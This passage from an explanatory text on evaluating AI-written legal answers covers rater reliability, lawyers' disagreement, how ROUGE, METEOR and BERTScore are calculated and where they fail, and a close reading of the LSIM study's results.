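The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a study averages more raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, as the ICC estimates it. If R₁ is the reliability of one lawyer's scores, the reliability of an average of k lawyers is

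Rₖ = k × R₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × R₁]

With a single-rater reliability of 0.50, three lawyers give

R₃ = 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 1.50 / 2 = 0.75

Each additional lawyer raises the average score's reliability by less. Five lawyers bring it to 0.83, and it takes nine to reach 0.90. The formula assumes that the added lawyers are as good as the first and make independent errors.

It also works backwards, which helps in reading published results. For the 45 German exam solutions described earlier, Nagl and colleagues report an ICC(2,k) of 0.84. Each solution had three blind reviews, so k is 3 and the figure describes the average of three. For one reviewer,

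R₁ = Rₖ / [k − (k − 1) × Rₖ] = 0.84 / (3 − 2 × 0.84) = 0.84 / 1.32 = 0.64

The study reports 0.63 for one reviewer, which matches apart from rounding. Anyone using a single reviewer per solution can expect a reliability near 0.63, well below 0.84.

Five people shared these reviews. The study describes their training as roughly that of law students around their first state examination. They scored each solution out of 100 on ten criteria, including its result, its coverage of the issues and its application of the law to the facts. The model-written solutions came from spring 2026 systems, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

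| Who wrote the solutions | Number | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 15 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| People using AI | 15 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Models | 15 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| All | 45 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The reviewers agreed least about solutions that people had written with AI. The total spread of marks was about the same for these as for the unaided solutions, so a larger share of it came from differences between reviewers rather than between solutions. Perhaps AI makes weak legal work read well, and reviewers differ in how much credit they give for that. With only 15 solutions in each group, the lower agreement may also be due to chance.

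On average, the highest and lowest of the three marks were 23.9 points apart, or 5.2 points on the scale from 0 to 18. Nagl and colleagues consider this in line with Hufeld's 6.47, but Hufeld had more graders. A range grows with their number because each new one may be the strictest or the most lenient. The marks in Hufeld's study had a standard deviation of 1.85, so the highest and lowest from three graders would typically be about three points apart. By that comparison, the reviewers in the newer study disagreed considerably more, although they had a detailed rubric. Their cases were harder, and the conversion to the 18-point scale is steep above the pass mark, where three more points out of 100 often raise the grade by one point.

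The ICC was 0.84 even though reviewers' scores for the same solution typically differed by 24 points, because the solutions varied so much in quality. The two solutions by Llama 4 averaged about 20 points and the two by Gemini 3.1 Pro about 76. Reviewers can differ by 24 points on a solution and still agree that Gemini's were better than Llama's. But one reviewer's preference between two solutions scoring 60 and 66 would mean little.

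### The ceiling on any metric

Noise in the lawyers' scores limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Suppose a metric measured the quality of each answer perfectly. The lawyers' average would still differ from it by their remaining errors, so the correlation would be below 1. If the ratings have reliability R, its expected value is

r(max) = √R

The square root appears because reliability is a ratio of variances, whereas a correlation depends on standard deviations.

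| Reliability of the ratings | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (one lawyer in the example above) | 0.71 |
| 0.64 (one reviewer in the German study) | 0.80 |
| 0.75 (three lawyers in the example above) | 0.87 |
| 0.84 (three reviewers in the German study) | 0.92 |

If a metric correlates at 0.60 with the scores of one lawyer whose reliability is 0.50, it reaches about 85% of the maximum possible correlation, which is 0.71, the square root of the reliability. The same 0.60 against the average scores of three reviewers, with a reliability of 0.84, is only about 65% of the maximum. When a study reports a metric's correlation without the reliability of the ratings, readers cannot tell whether a low correlation comes from a bad metric or from inconsistent scoring by the lawyers.

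The ceiling limits the expected correlation, so a metric can exceed it by chance in a small sample. It applies to correlations computed over single answers. The ceiling on a system-level correlation is usually much higher, because a system's average score over a hundred questions is far more reliable than its score on one.

The calculated ceiling also depends on the type of ICC. ICC(2,k) counts differences in strictness between lawyers as error. If the same three lawyers rate every answer, their strictness shifts all the averages equally and doesn't affect a correlation, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher than the formula gives. Differences in strictness do affect the correlation when different lawyers rate different answers, as in the German study.

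A correlation near the ceiling set by the lawyers' reliability does not prove that a metric measures legal quality. If the lawyers and the metric all favour long answers, this shared bias raises both the lawyers' reliability and the metric's correlation with their scores.

### Marking statements one by one

If disagreement comes partly from the way lawyers mark, changing the marking format should reduce it. Enguehard and colleagues tested two formats on 150 answers about contracts, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In one, two lawyers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance. In the other, the lawyers received the answers already divided into separate statements and used the four tags described earlier.

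| | Whole answers, 1 to 5 | Separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The results by contract type show that the agreement figures are simply the share of answers on which the lawyers agreed. They agreed about correctness on 115 of the 150 answers in the first format and on 132 in the second. They agreed about relevance on 80 in the first format and 81 in the second. Agreement on correctness rose for eight of the twelve contract types and fell for one.

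None of these figures corrects for chance, which matters here because typically more than 90% of answers were fully correct. Two lawyers who each gave the top score to 90% of answers at random would agree on at least 81%, so 0.88 is less impressive than it looks. The rise from 0.77 is better evidence because it compares the same kind of figure in both formats.

Enguehard and colleagues attribute the rise to factual correctness leaving less room for interpretation. That explains why agreement is higher on correctness than on relevance, but not why it rose. A more likely cause is that the separate statements make it clearer what the lawyers are scoring. On the 1 to 5 scale, one lawyer might call an answer "mostly correct" because it omits something, while another calls it "completely correct" because nothing in it is false. In the second format, lawyers tag omissions separately, so both would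 give an answer with no false statements full marks for correctness.

To judge relevance, each lawyer still has to decide what the reader needed to know. Dividing the answer into statements gives them the same list to tag, but no list of what is missing. One may think that a clause on late payment belongs in an answer about payment terms, and the other may not. Enguehard and colleagues say that relevance depends on the task and that the profession has no common standard for it. A reference answer or a list of required points, agreed in advance, would provide a standard. Even without one, the tags show which statements the lawyers disagreed about, which can help organisers improve the instructions.

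### What to do when lawyers disagree

Averaging is sensible when the gap between scores is small. The Bavarian exam rules, as Hufeld describes them, call for averaging two marks that are no more than two points apart and bringing in a third grader when the gap is three or more. In his data, a third of all possible pairs of marks for the same answer differed by at least three points. On a scale from 1 to 5, organisers could average scores that are one point apart and review any that differ by more.

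Discussion is most useful before the main rating starts. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), a team classified paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning. Every week for a semester, they calculated their agreement, discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on most, and revised their written instructions. If lawyers instead discuss answers during the main rating, a junior lawyer may give way to a senior one, and their final scores will agree even if nobody was persuaded. Organisers should calculate agreement from the scores the lawyers gave before any discussion.

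In adjudication, another lawyer settles the dispute. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) used this method for French court decisions. Two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a passage applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 items, but kappa was only 0.33 because about half of the answers to a yes-or-no question like this would match by chance. A third annotator decided the other 339. Every item therefore gets a definite label, but a third of the labels depend on one person's judgment. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), the arbiter could only choose between the labels that the original annotators had proposed. With numerical scores, a third opinion may not fall between the first two. Hufeld mentions a published case in which the deciding mark was six points below the first.

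Organisers can also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. Nagl and colleagues treat legal grading as a range of plausible expert judgments rather than one true mark. At a minimum, a study can publish each lawyer's scores and the share of answers on which the lawyers differed by two points or more. Readers can then distinguish scores of 3, 3 and 3 from scores of 1, 3 and 5, which have the same average.

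### Disagreement as information and as error

Competent lawyers disagree about some questions because the law doesn't settle them. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the core of a legal concept, where its application is clear, from its penumbra, where it is uncertain. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* finds the pattern of disagreement in its data consistent with this distinction and argues that the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. If so, an average or a casting vote discards the fact that another competent lawyer might advise the opposite, which a client would want to know. It also penalises a model for taking a defensible position that most raters didn't share.

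Hufeld argues that competing opinions, though part of legal life and important to the rule of law, don't excuse poor marking, because an exam whose result depends on the grader looks opaque and unfair. The exam tested the basics of administrative law after about eight weeks of lectures, so unsettled law can hardly explain why one answer received both a 4 and a 14. More likely, the graders had different ideas of what a student at that stage should achieve.

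Other research also traces disagreement to the task. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two legal experts marked the words in case descriptions that mattered for the outcome, and differed mainly because they were given too little information about the legal context. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (2026), Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues had 14 graders mark 16 administrative law exams. Eight received a scheme that assigned points to each part of the solution, and six received only the outline solution. Strecker and colleagues conclude that such schemes make marking more objective.

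If graders stop disagreeing once they have better instructions, their disagreement was probably not about unsettled law, because instructions don't change the law. The exception is when the new instructions include a points scheme that gives points to only one side of a legal dispute. Graders will then agree only because they can't give credit to the other side. To avoid this, the scheme must allow credit for any defensible answer.

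When two lawyers' scores differ by two points or more, the organisers can ask each for a one-sentence reason to find out which kind of disagreement it is. Suppose they do this for the answer that scored 1, 3 and 5 for accuracy. If lawyer 3 overlooked an exception in the statute, lawyer 3 should correct the score, and the organisers should keep the original on record. If lawyer 1 deducted points for an omission that the others counted under usefulness, the instructions need a clearer rule and all three should score the answer again. But if lawyers 1 and 3 disagree about how the courts would decide the point, their scores should stay as they are, and the organisers should mark the question as disputed and report its results separately.

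## How ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore are calculated

Lawyers often disagree when they score the same answer, whereas a program that calculates ROUGE always gives the same two texts the same score if the software and its settings stay the same. This consistency is of little use if the program gives high scores to dangerous answers.

The example below shows how this can happen. The reference is the first sentence of the lawyer's reply to the woman who wanted to drop the charges, from the study by Yao and colleagues, with the words "by the Commonwealth" removed. The two answers are invented.

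| | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | once charges are filed you no longer have the ability to drop them | 13 |
| Wrong answer | once charges are filed you still have the ability to drop them | 12 |
| Right answer | only the prosecutor can dismiss the case now | 8 |

### ROUGE: shared words and word pairs

ROUGE-1, the simplest version, counts the words that an answer has in common with the reference. With m for the number of shared words, c for the number of words in the answer and r for the number in the reference:

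Precision = m / c

Recall = m / r

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

Precision is the share of the answer that also appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the answer. F1 combines the two as it does in LeMAJ. The wrong answer has 11 of its 12 words in common with the 13-word reference, so its precision is 11/12 = 0.92, its recall is 11/13 = 0.85, and its F1 is 22/25 = 0.88.

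The right answer contains "the" twice, but the reference contains it only once, and ROUGE counts each word of the reference at most once. So m is 1, and F1 is 2/21, or about 0.10.

ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has 12 such pairs and the wrong answer has 11. Replacing "no longer" with "still" removes three of the reference's pairs, which leaves nine shared pairs and an F1 of 18/23 = 0.78. The right answer shares no pairs with the reference and scores 0.

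ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In the wrong answer this series has 11 words, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 here. The two differ when words change places. Suppose the reference is "the landlord must notify the tenant" and the answer is "the tenant must notify the landlord". The answer puts the duty on the wrong person, but all three scores are high. ROUGE-1 is 1, because both texts contain the same six words. ROUGE-2 is 0.80, and ROUGE-L is 0.67 because only "the … must notify the" keeps its order.

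Lin's 2004 paper defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Recall alone suits summaries with a fixed maximum length, but without a limit, a writer could raise it just by adding words. Most studies now report the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) notes that this choice had no empirical motivation, and that from 2005 the main summarisation competition instead used the recall of ROUGE-2 and of another variant.

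### METEOR: matching, recall and word order

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses of BLEU, an older translation metric, above all that it does not measure recall. The calculation has three steps.

First, METEOR pairs each word of the answer with at most one word of the reference. It starts with identical words, then pairs words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and finally synonyms listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. If several pairings are possible, it chooses the one in which the fewest lines would cross if someone wrote the texts one above the other and connected the paired words.

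Second, it combines precision and recall into an average that gives recall nine times the weight:

Fmean = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision) = 10m / (c + 9r)

Third, it deducts a penalty for broken order. A chunk is a run of paired words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

The wrong answer has 11 pairs in two chunks, one on each side of "still". Its Fmean is 110/129 = 0.853 and its penalty is only 0.003, so its METEOR score is 0.85. The right answer has one pair, so its Fmean is 10/125 = 0.08. Because a single pair is also a single chunk, the penalty is at its maximum of 0.5, which halves the score to 0.04. If the dictionary lists "dismiss" as a synonym of "drop", the score doubles to 0.08, still less than a tenth of the wrong answer's.

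| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| METEOR, exact matches only | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The order penalty doesn't lower the score much in the landlord and tenant example either. The six paired words form four chunks, so the penalty is 0.15 and the sentence with the reversed duty still scores 0.85.

The evidence for weighting recall more heavily than precision comes from translation. On seven Chinese-to-English systems, Banerjee and Lavie found that recall alone had a system-level correlation of 0.941 with human scores, compared with 0.752 for precision alone. These results support including recall but give little support for weighting it nine to one, because plain F1 reached 0.948 and the weighted average 0.952. The full METEOR metric reached 0.964, but its correlation for single sentences from the same systems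 was only 0.331.

### Long answers and short references

The lawyers' replies in the Justia collection average 40 words, and models often write several times as much. Suppose a 250-word answer contains every word of a 40-word reference. Its recall is 1 but its precision is at most 40/250, so its ROUGE-1 F1 can't exceed

2 × 40 / (250 + 40) = 0.28

It doesn't matter whether the other 210 words are padding or good legal advice. METEOR is far more lenient because of the weight it gives to recall:

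| Length of answer | Highest ROUGE-1 F1 | Highest METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 words | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 250 words | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 500 words | 0.15 | 0.47 |

ROUGE and METEOR can therefore rank the same answers differently. A 40-word answer that shares only 12 words with the reference has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.30, slightly higher than the 250-word answer that contains all 40 of the reference's words. METEOR gives the short answer at most 0.30. It gives the long answer at least 0.33, even if the matching words are completely scattered, and 0.66 if they are together.

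The highest possible score also changes from question to question. LLaMA-2-13B's reply about the charges has about 230 words and the lawyer's has about 90, so its ROUGE-1 can't exceed 0.56. When the parent asked about the phone, the lawyer wrote 17 words, so a 230-word reply can't score above 0.14. An average over both questions therefore depends partly on how long the lawyers' answers are.

METEOR is lenient towards long answers, so a system can add two paragraphs of general remarks to every answer and lose little, even though the reader has to search through them for the one sentence that matters. If one system leads only on ROUGE-1 F1, or only on METEOR, the first thing to check is the average length of each system's answers.

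### BERTScore: comparing word vectors

ROUGE gives no credit for "dismiss" in place of "drop", and METEOR gives credit only if its dictionary lists the two words as synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the better paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars".

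BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is much smaller than a modern chatbot and produces vectors instead of answers. The program divides both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence. "Charges" gets a different vector in a sentence about a prosecutor than in one about a bank account. For two vectors x and y, the program calculates the cosine similarity:

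cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. Precision is the average similarity between the answer's tokens and their matches, recall is the same average for the reference's tokens, and F1 combines them as before.

Take the reference "drop charges" and the answer "dismiss the case", with these invented similarities:

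| | drop | charges |
|---|---|---|
| dismiss | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| case | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, so precision, their average, is 0.63. The highest values in the columns are 0.8 and 0.7, so recall, their average, is 0.75. F1 is 0.69, and ROUGE-1 would be 0.

The right answer about the charges would benefit in the same way. "Dismiss" would match "drop" fairly well, and "case" would match "charges". Both instances of "the" could match the single one in the reference, because BERTScore lets several tokens share a match. But "prosecutor", the most useful word in the answer, has no close counterpart in the reference.

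The wrong answer's exact BERTScore depends on the model, but the formula makes a high score almost unavoidable. Suppose the 11 shared words have identical vectors in both sentences. Even if "still", "no" and "longer" scored 0, precision would be 11/12 and recall 11/13, which gives the same 0.88 as ROUGE-1. In practice, the shared words score slightly below 1 because their contexts differ, while "still" scores above 0 because its vector partly resembles that of some word in the reference. The right answer is very unlikely to score as high, because nearly all its matches are between different words.

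BERTScore handles negation poorly for two reasons. First, one word in twelve has little weight in an average, however much it changes the meaning. Second, the models BERTScore uses are trained to predict missing words from their context. "Still" and "no longer" fit many of the same gaps, so this training has only a limited tendency to push their vectors apart.

Zhang and colleagues found similar failures with facts. They ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to reference translations. One translation said that Hungary had closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. Human judges ranked it 413th, but BERTScore ranked it 135th. Another named poor English instead of poor German as an obstacle to finding work. Human judges ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore also failed to match 5 ft 11 in with its metric equivalent, about 1.80 metres. In the same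 way, it could score a legal answer too high despite a wrong hearing date, or too low for saying "two weeks" where the reference has "14 days".

Another of their tests used sentence pairs like the one about the landlord and the tenant, where swapping words can turn a flight from New York to Florida into a flight from Florida to New York. The team measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a pair with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5.

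| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BERTScore is clearly the best of the three metrics on the harder pairs, because the vector it uses for each word depends on the surrounding words. It still gets nearly a third of those pairs wrong.

The program can also give rare words more weight by using the inverse document frequency, or idf, which is the negative logarithm of the share of reference answers that contain the word. This suits names and technical terms but gives too little weight to negation. If "not" appears in half the references and "arraignment" in one in a hundred, "arraignment" has nearly seven times the weight.

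### Why BERTScores look so alike

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but the vectors from these models tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high similarity. Zhang, Kishore and Wu, in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, note that scores from the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A score of 0.85 can therefore look good even though it may be close to the score of two unrelated sentences.

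Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. The developers paired sentences at random from a large collection of text, calculated their average BERTScore, and used it as a baseline b:

Rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, an answer no closer to its reference than a random sentence scores about 0, and an identical one still scores 1. In the example on the package's download page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, a gap of 0.01 between two systems becomes 0.06. Rescaling only shifts and stretches the scale, so the systems keep their order, the correlation with lawyers' ratings stays the same, and the larger gap is not new evidence that one system is better.

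A BERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the vectors, because each model has its own typical range. Yao and colleagues report BERTScores from 0.81 to 0.83 but don't name the model in their description of the metrics. If they used the default for English, all their systems scored about the same as random sentence pairs or slightly lower. The baseline for random pairs comes from single sentences, so it is only a rough guide to longer answers, and the differences between systems may still be meaningful. The Colombian benchmark's BERTScores of about 0.70 don't mean that its answers were worse, since Spanish has a different default model.

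By default, the developers' package uses the large RoBERTa model for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese, and one multilingual BERT for most other languages, including German and Korean. The gec-metrics package (*gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore module*) uses a smaller BERT and rescales scores by default, while modern-bert-score (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*) defaults to a newer model without rescaling. Hugging Face's version, which many researchers use, also doesn't rescale by default. Two teams could therefore both run BERTScore with default settings on the same answers and publish very different numbers.

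RoBERTa and BERT accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the package cuts off the rest, so a mistake in the conclusion of a full exam solution does not affect its score. The package's PyPI page suggests using a model that can handle longer text.

### Settings that change the score

A program has to split text into words before it can count the words two texts share. Splitting at spaces and punctuation works reasonably well in English, but Chinese has no spaces between words, Korean attaches particles to nouns, and German joins nouns into long compounds. The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 of three pairs of short phrases.

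| Phrases | Meaning | Split at spaces | Finer split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 合同无效 / 合同有效 | "The contract is void" / "The contract is valid" | 0 | 0.50 by word, 0.75 by character |
| 계약은 무효이다 / 계약이 무효이다 | "The contract is void", with different particles | 0.50 | 0.80 by word part |
| Kündigungsfrist / Frist zur Kündigung | "Notice period", as one word and as three | 0 | 0.80 with the compound split |

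Splitting the text into smaller units raises the scores of the Korean and German paraphrases, as it should, but it also raises the score of two Chinese sentences with opposite meanings. No split is right for every purpose, so researchers have to report which one they used.

Google's rouge_score package for Python was made for English and can fail completely on other languages. By default, it keeps only digits and the unaccented letters a to z. Two identical answers in Chinese characters score 0 because nothing is left to compare. In German, "Kündigung" becomes "k" and "ndigung", and the German phrases in the table score 0.33 because they share the fragment "k". Researchers can supply their own method of splitting the text, and they can check whether they need to by scoring two identical answers.

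METEOR also needs lists of stems and synonyms. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues counted five languages that METEOR fully supported and eleven that it partly supported. In other languages, METEOR may do little more than count exact matches.

Stemming can have a large effect on the scores of short texts. If the reference is "the prosecutor decides" and the answer is "prosecutors decide", ROUGE-1 is 0 without stemming and 0.80 with it. *CiteBench* (2022), which presents a collection of scientific texts, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers replaced one ROUGE package with another, because only one of the packages stems words by default. That rise is as large as LSIM's lead in ROUGE-1 over plain LLaMA-2-13B. It doesn't cast doubt on the lead if the team scored both systems with the same package, but ROUGE scores from studies that used different packages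 can't be compared.

Some programs also remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Common English stop-word lists include "not", so removing these words makes "you may not appeal" and "you may appeal" identical. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that the most popular Python version of ROUGE uses a different stop-word list from Lin's original program, and that studies rarely specify such details.

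Implementations of ROUGE can differ even in their basic counts. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Ganesan (2018) compared a new version with the original program and found that the original seemed to add 1 to all counts for ROUGE-2 and above. If that includes the count of matches, the right answer about the charges gets a ROUGE-2 of about 0.10 even though it shares no two consecutive words with the reference answer. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018) reports lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores with a Python version than with the original, and strongly advises researchers to always name the implementation they use.

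A second reference helps when an answer uses different words from the first. If another lawyer writes "only the prosecutor can drop the case", the right answer's ROUGE-1 against this reference is 0.80, and the wrong answer's is 0.21.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Second reference | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Best of the two | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 0.55 |

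When there are several references, METEOR and BERTScore use the best match, while ROUGE programs may use the best or the average. Under either rule, the right answer's score rises a great deal but remains below the wrong answer's. More references would raise the scores of other correct phrasings, but under the best-match rule they could never lower the wrong answer's score of 0.88.

The choice between precision, recall and F1 can matter more than the choice of metric. Zhang and colleagues correlated BERTScore with human judgments of twelve image-captioning systems. The correlation was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision, all calculated from the same vectors. The researchers suggest that the judges cared mainly about whether a caption named the main objects. For translation, F1 was the most reliable. A legal question may resemble either task, depending on whether omissions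 or unnecessary additions do more harm, so researchers should choose a measure before they see which one favours their system.

Most programs calculate a system's overall score by scoring each answer and averaging the results. Banerjee and Lavie instead added up the counts from all the texts and then applied the formula once, which gives long answers and references more influence on the overall score.

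A usable report of an overlap score therefore includes the package and version, how it splits and stems words, the number of references and how it combines them, and whether the score is recall or F1. For BERTScore, it also includes the model, the layer the vectors come from, and whether the team used idf weights or rescaling. The developers' package prints most of these BERTScore settings as a one-line code that authors can copy into their papers.

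### What the scores can measure

The formulas determine which changes to an answer lower its score the most. The next table shows the effect of making one change at a time to an exact copy of a 40-word reference, which scores 1 on both metrics.

| Change to the answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| One word changes, and a ten-day deadline becomes thirty days | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The answer gains 20 words with the correct address and opening hours of the court office | 0.80 | 0.95 |
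| A lawyer rewrites it in plainer language and keeps half the words | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

The wrong deadline could make the reader lose the case, but it lowers the answer's scores the least of the three changes. The other two would probably make the answer better for most readers.

Overlap metrics measure accuracy only indirectly, through the words an answer shares with a correct reference. An answer that names the right statute, court and remedy will tend to share more of them. These metrics can't check whether a cited case exists. BERTScore matches more correct paraphrases than ROUGE or METEOR, but it also compares the answer only with the reference and doesn't check it against the law.

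Specificity seems easier to measure, because a specific answer and a specific reference share unusual words such as "firearm" or "eviction". A vague answer has fewer of these, although matches on "the", "you" and "lawyer" still raise its score. However, the metrics compare the answer with the reference, not with the question. The lawyer who replied about the charges didn't mention the boyfriend's criminal record, so a model that discusses the record loses precision, even though the record is relevant to the question. On questions about contracts, Enguehard and colleagues found only weak correlations between these metrics and lawyers' scores for relevance.

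Practical usefulness is the quality furthest from what the formulas measure. Recall will fall if an answer omits a step that the reference includes, and METEOR's penalty may rise if the steps are in a different order. None of the metrics takes account of the reader, so an answer gets the same score whether it is for a tenant, a law student or a judge. Ehud Reiter, who researches computer-generated text, wrote in *why is rouge so popular* (2022) that he was not aware of any solid evidence that ROUGE predicts the real-world usefulness of summaries, and that it had predicted usefulness poorly in a student project he knew of.

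## One study read closely, with three lawyers, three systems and five metrics

Yao and colleagues, who introduced LSIM, published lawyers' ratings and overlap scores for the same three systems, so readers can compare the two. The study dates from February 2025 and uses language models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind the best of late 2026. Its age doesn't matter much here, because the same checks apply to a study of any model.

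The 16,190 Justia questions have 20,400 replies from lawyers. The team put 12,952 of the questions, with their replies, in a database for the systems to search, used 2,590 for training and kept 648 for testing. Where a question has more than one reply, the team doesn't explain which one it used as the reference answer.

LSIM first reduces a question to a chain of up to four facts and legal rules. For someone arrested with a meth pipe, the chain is "evidence, possession". A small neural network then extends the chain with points that a lawyer would probably raise, such as "controlled substance". In training, this network earns a reward for each point that also occurs in the real lawyer's reply. A second network uses the question's wording and the chain to find the three most relevant questions in the database. Finally, a language model writes the answer from the new question, its chain, and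 the three old questions with their replies.

Three legal professionals rated answers from LLaMA-3-8B alone, a system with ordinary retrieval, and LSIM. Ordinary retrieval here finds similar questions by comparing vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The raters saw the answers in random order without the systems' names and scored them independently on the three criteria described earlier, and the team averaged their scores. The team doesn't name the language model behind the second and third systems in this test, but it was presumably LLaMA-3-8B, as the table below assumes. The overlap scores are multiplied by 100.

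| | LLaMA-3-8B alone | Ordinary retrieval | LSIM | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.08 | 4.35 | 4.65 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Specificity | 4.33 | 4.35 | 4.47 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Practical usefulness | 4.25 | 4.41 | 4.65 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| METEOR | 17.13 | 18.62 | 21.00 | +1.49 | +2.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 11.56 | 13.82 | 16.30 | +2.26 | +2.48 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1.69 | 2.24 | 2.63 | +0.55 | +0.39 |
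| ROUGE-L | 10.62 | 12.53 | 14.74 | +1.91 | +2.21 |
| BERTScore | 81.91 | 82.52 | 83.23 | +0.61 | +0.71 |

### The same order eight times

All eight measures rank LSIM first, ordinary retrieval second and the plain model last. This agreement is limited support for the metrics, because a random ranking of three systems would match the lawyers' one time in six. The eight measures also aren't independent, since the same three lawyers gave all the ratings, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L count mostly the same words.

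With only three systems, correlation coefficients add little. Pearson's r is 1.00 between accuracy and ROUGE-1, and 0.93 between specificity and ROUGE-1. But when two measures rank three systems in the same order, r is always at least 0.5, and it is close to 1 if the middle system scores about halfway between the other two on both. Even if the measures were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.93, positive or negative, would occur nearly a quarter of the time with three data points.

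The sizes of the steps are more informative. ROUGE-1 and accuracy each rise by about the same amount in both steps. Specificity hardly moves in the first step and rises six times as much in the second. Someone with only the ROUGE-1 scores would have expected ordinary retrieval to make the answers noticeably more specific, but the lawyers saw almost no difference.

The lawyers rated the plain model higher for practical usefulness (4.25) than for accuracy (4.08). This is surprising, because errors make an answer unfit to send and so should lower usefulness at least as much as accuracy. Perhaps the lawyers forgave small errors when they judged usefulness, or deducted accuracy points for things they thought would not matter to the user. Their individual scores would help to show which.

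### When the metrics rank systems differently

Yao and colleagues also ran LSIM with LLaMA-2-13B and GPT-4o, and here the metrics no longer agree with one another.

| System | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B alone | 17.09 | 13.13 | 1.91 | 12.09 | 81.24 |
| LLaMA-3-8B alone | 17.13 | 11.56 | 1.69 | 10.62 | 81.91 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.92 | 12.36 | 2.20 | 11.46 | 81.60 |
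| LSIM with LLaMA-2-13B | 20.55 | 16.10 | 2.58 | 14.52 | 83.12 |
| LSIM with LLaMA-3-8B | 21.00 | 16.30 | 2.63 | 14.74 | 83.23 |
| LSIM with GPT-4o | 21.54 | 14.09 | 2.31 | 12.94 | 82.68 |

Of the three versions of LSIM, the one with GPT-4o scores highest on METEOR and lowest on the other four metrics. Which plain model scores best also depends on the metric. LLaMA-2-13B scores highest on ROUGE-1, GPT-4o on METEOR and LLaMA-3-8B on BERTScore, although BERTScore values, as usual, lie in a narrow band.

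The lawyers didn't rate these versions, so nobody knows how they would have ranked them. GPT-4o was a much stronger general model than LLaMA-2-13B, which makes the ROUGE-1 ranking suspicious. The most likely cause is length, because ROUGE's F1 penalizes long answers far more than METEOR does when the reference is short, but the study doesn't report the average length of each system's answers.

Even with the same model, LSIM's lead over ordinary retrieval depends on the metric. With GPT-4o, LSIM scores 2.85 points higher on METEOR, but both score 2.31 on ROUGE-2. The study still describes LSIM as the best in all its results.

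### How many questions such a comparison needs

Whether a gap of 0.30 or 0.02 is real depends on how many questions the lawyers rated and how much the gap varied from question to question. Let δ be the true average difference between two systems, and σ the standard deviation of the difference on single questions, after averaging the lawyers' scores. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

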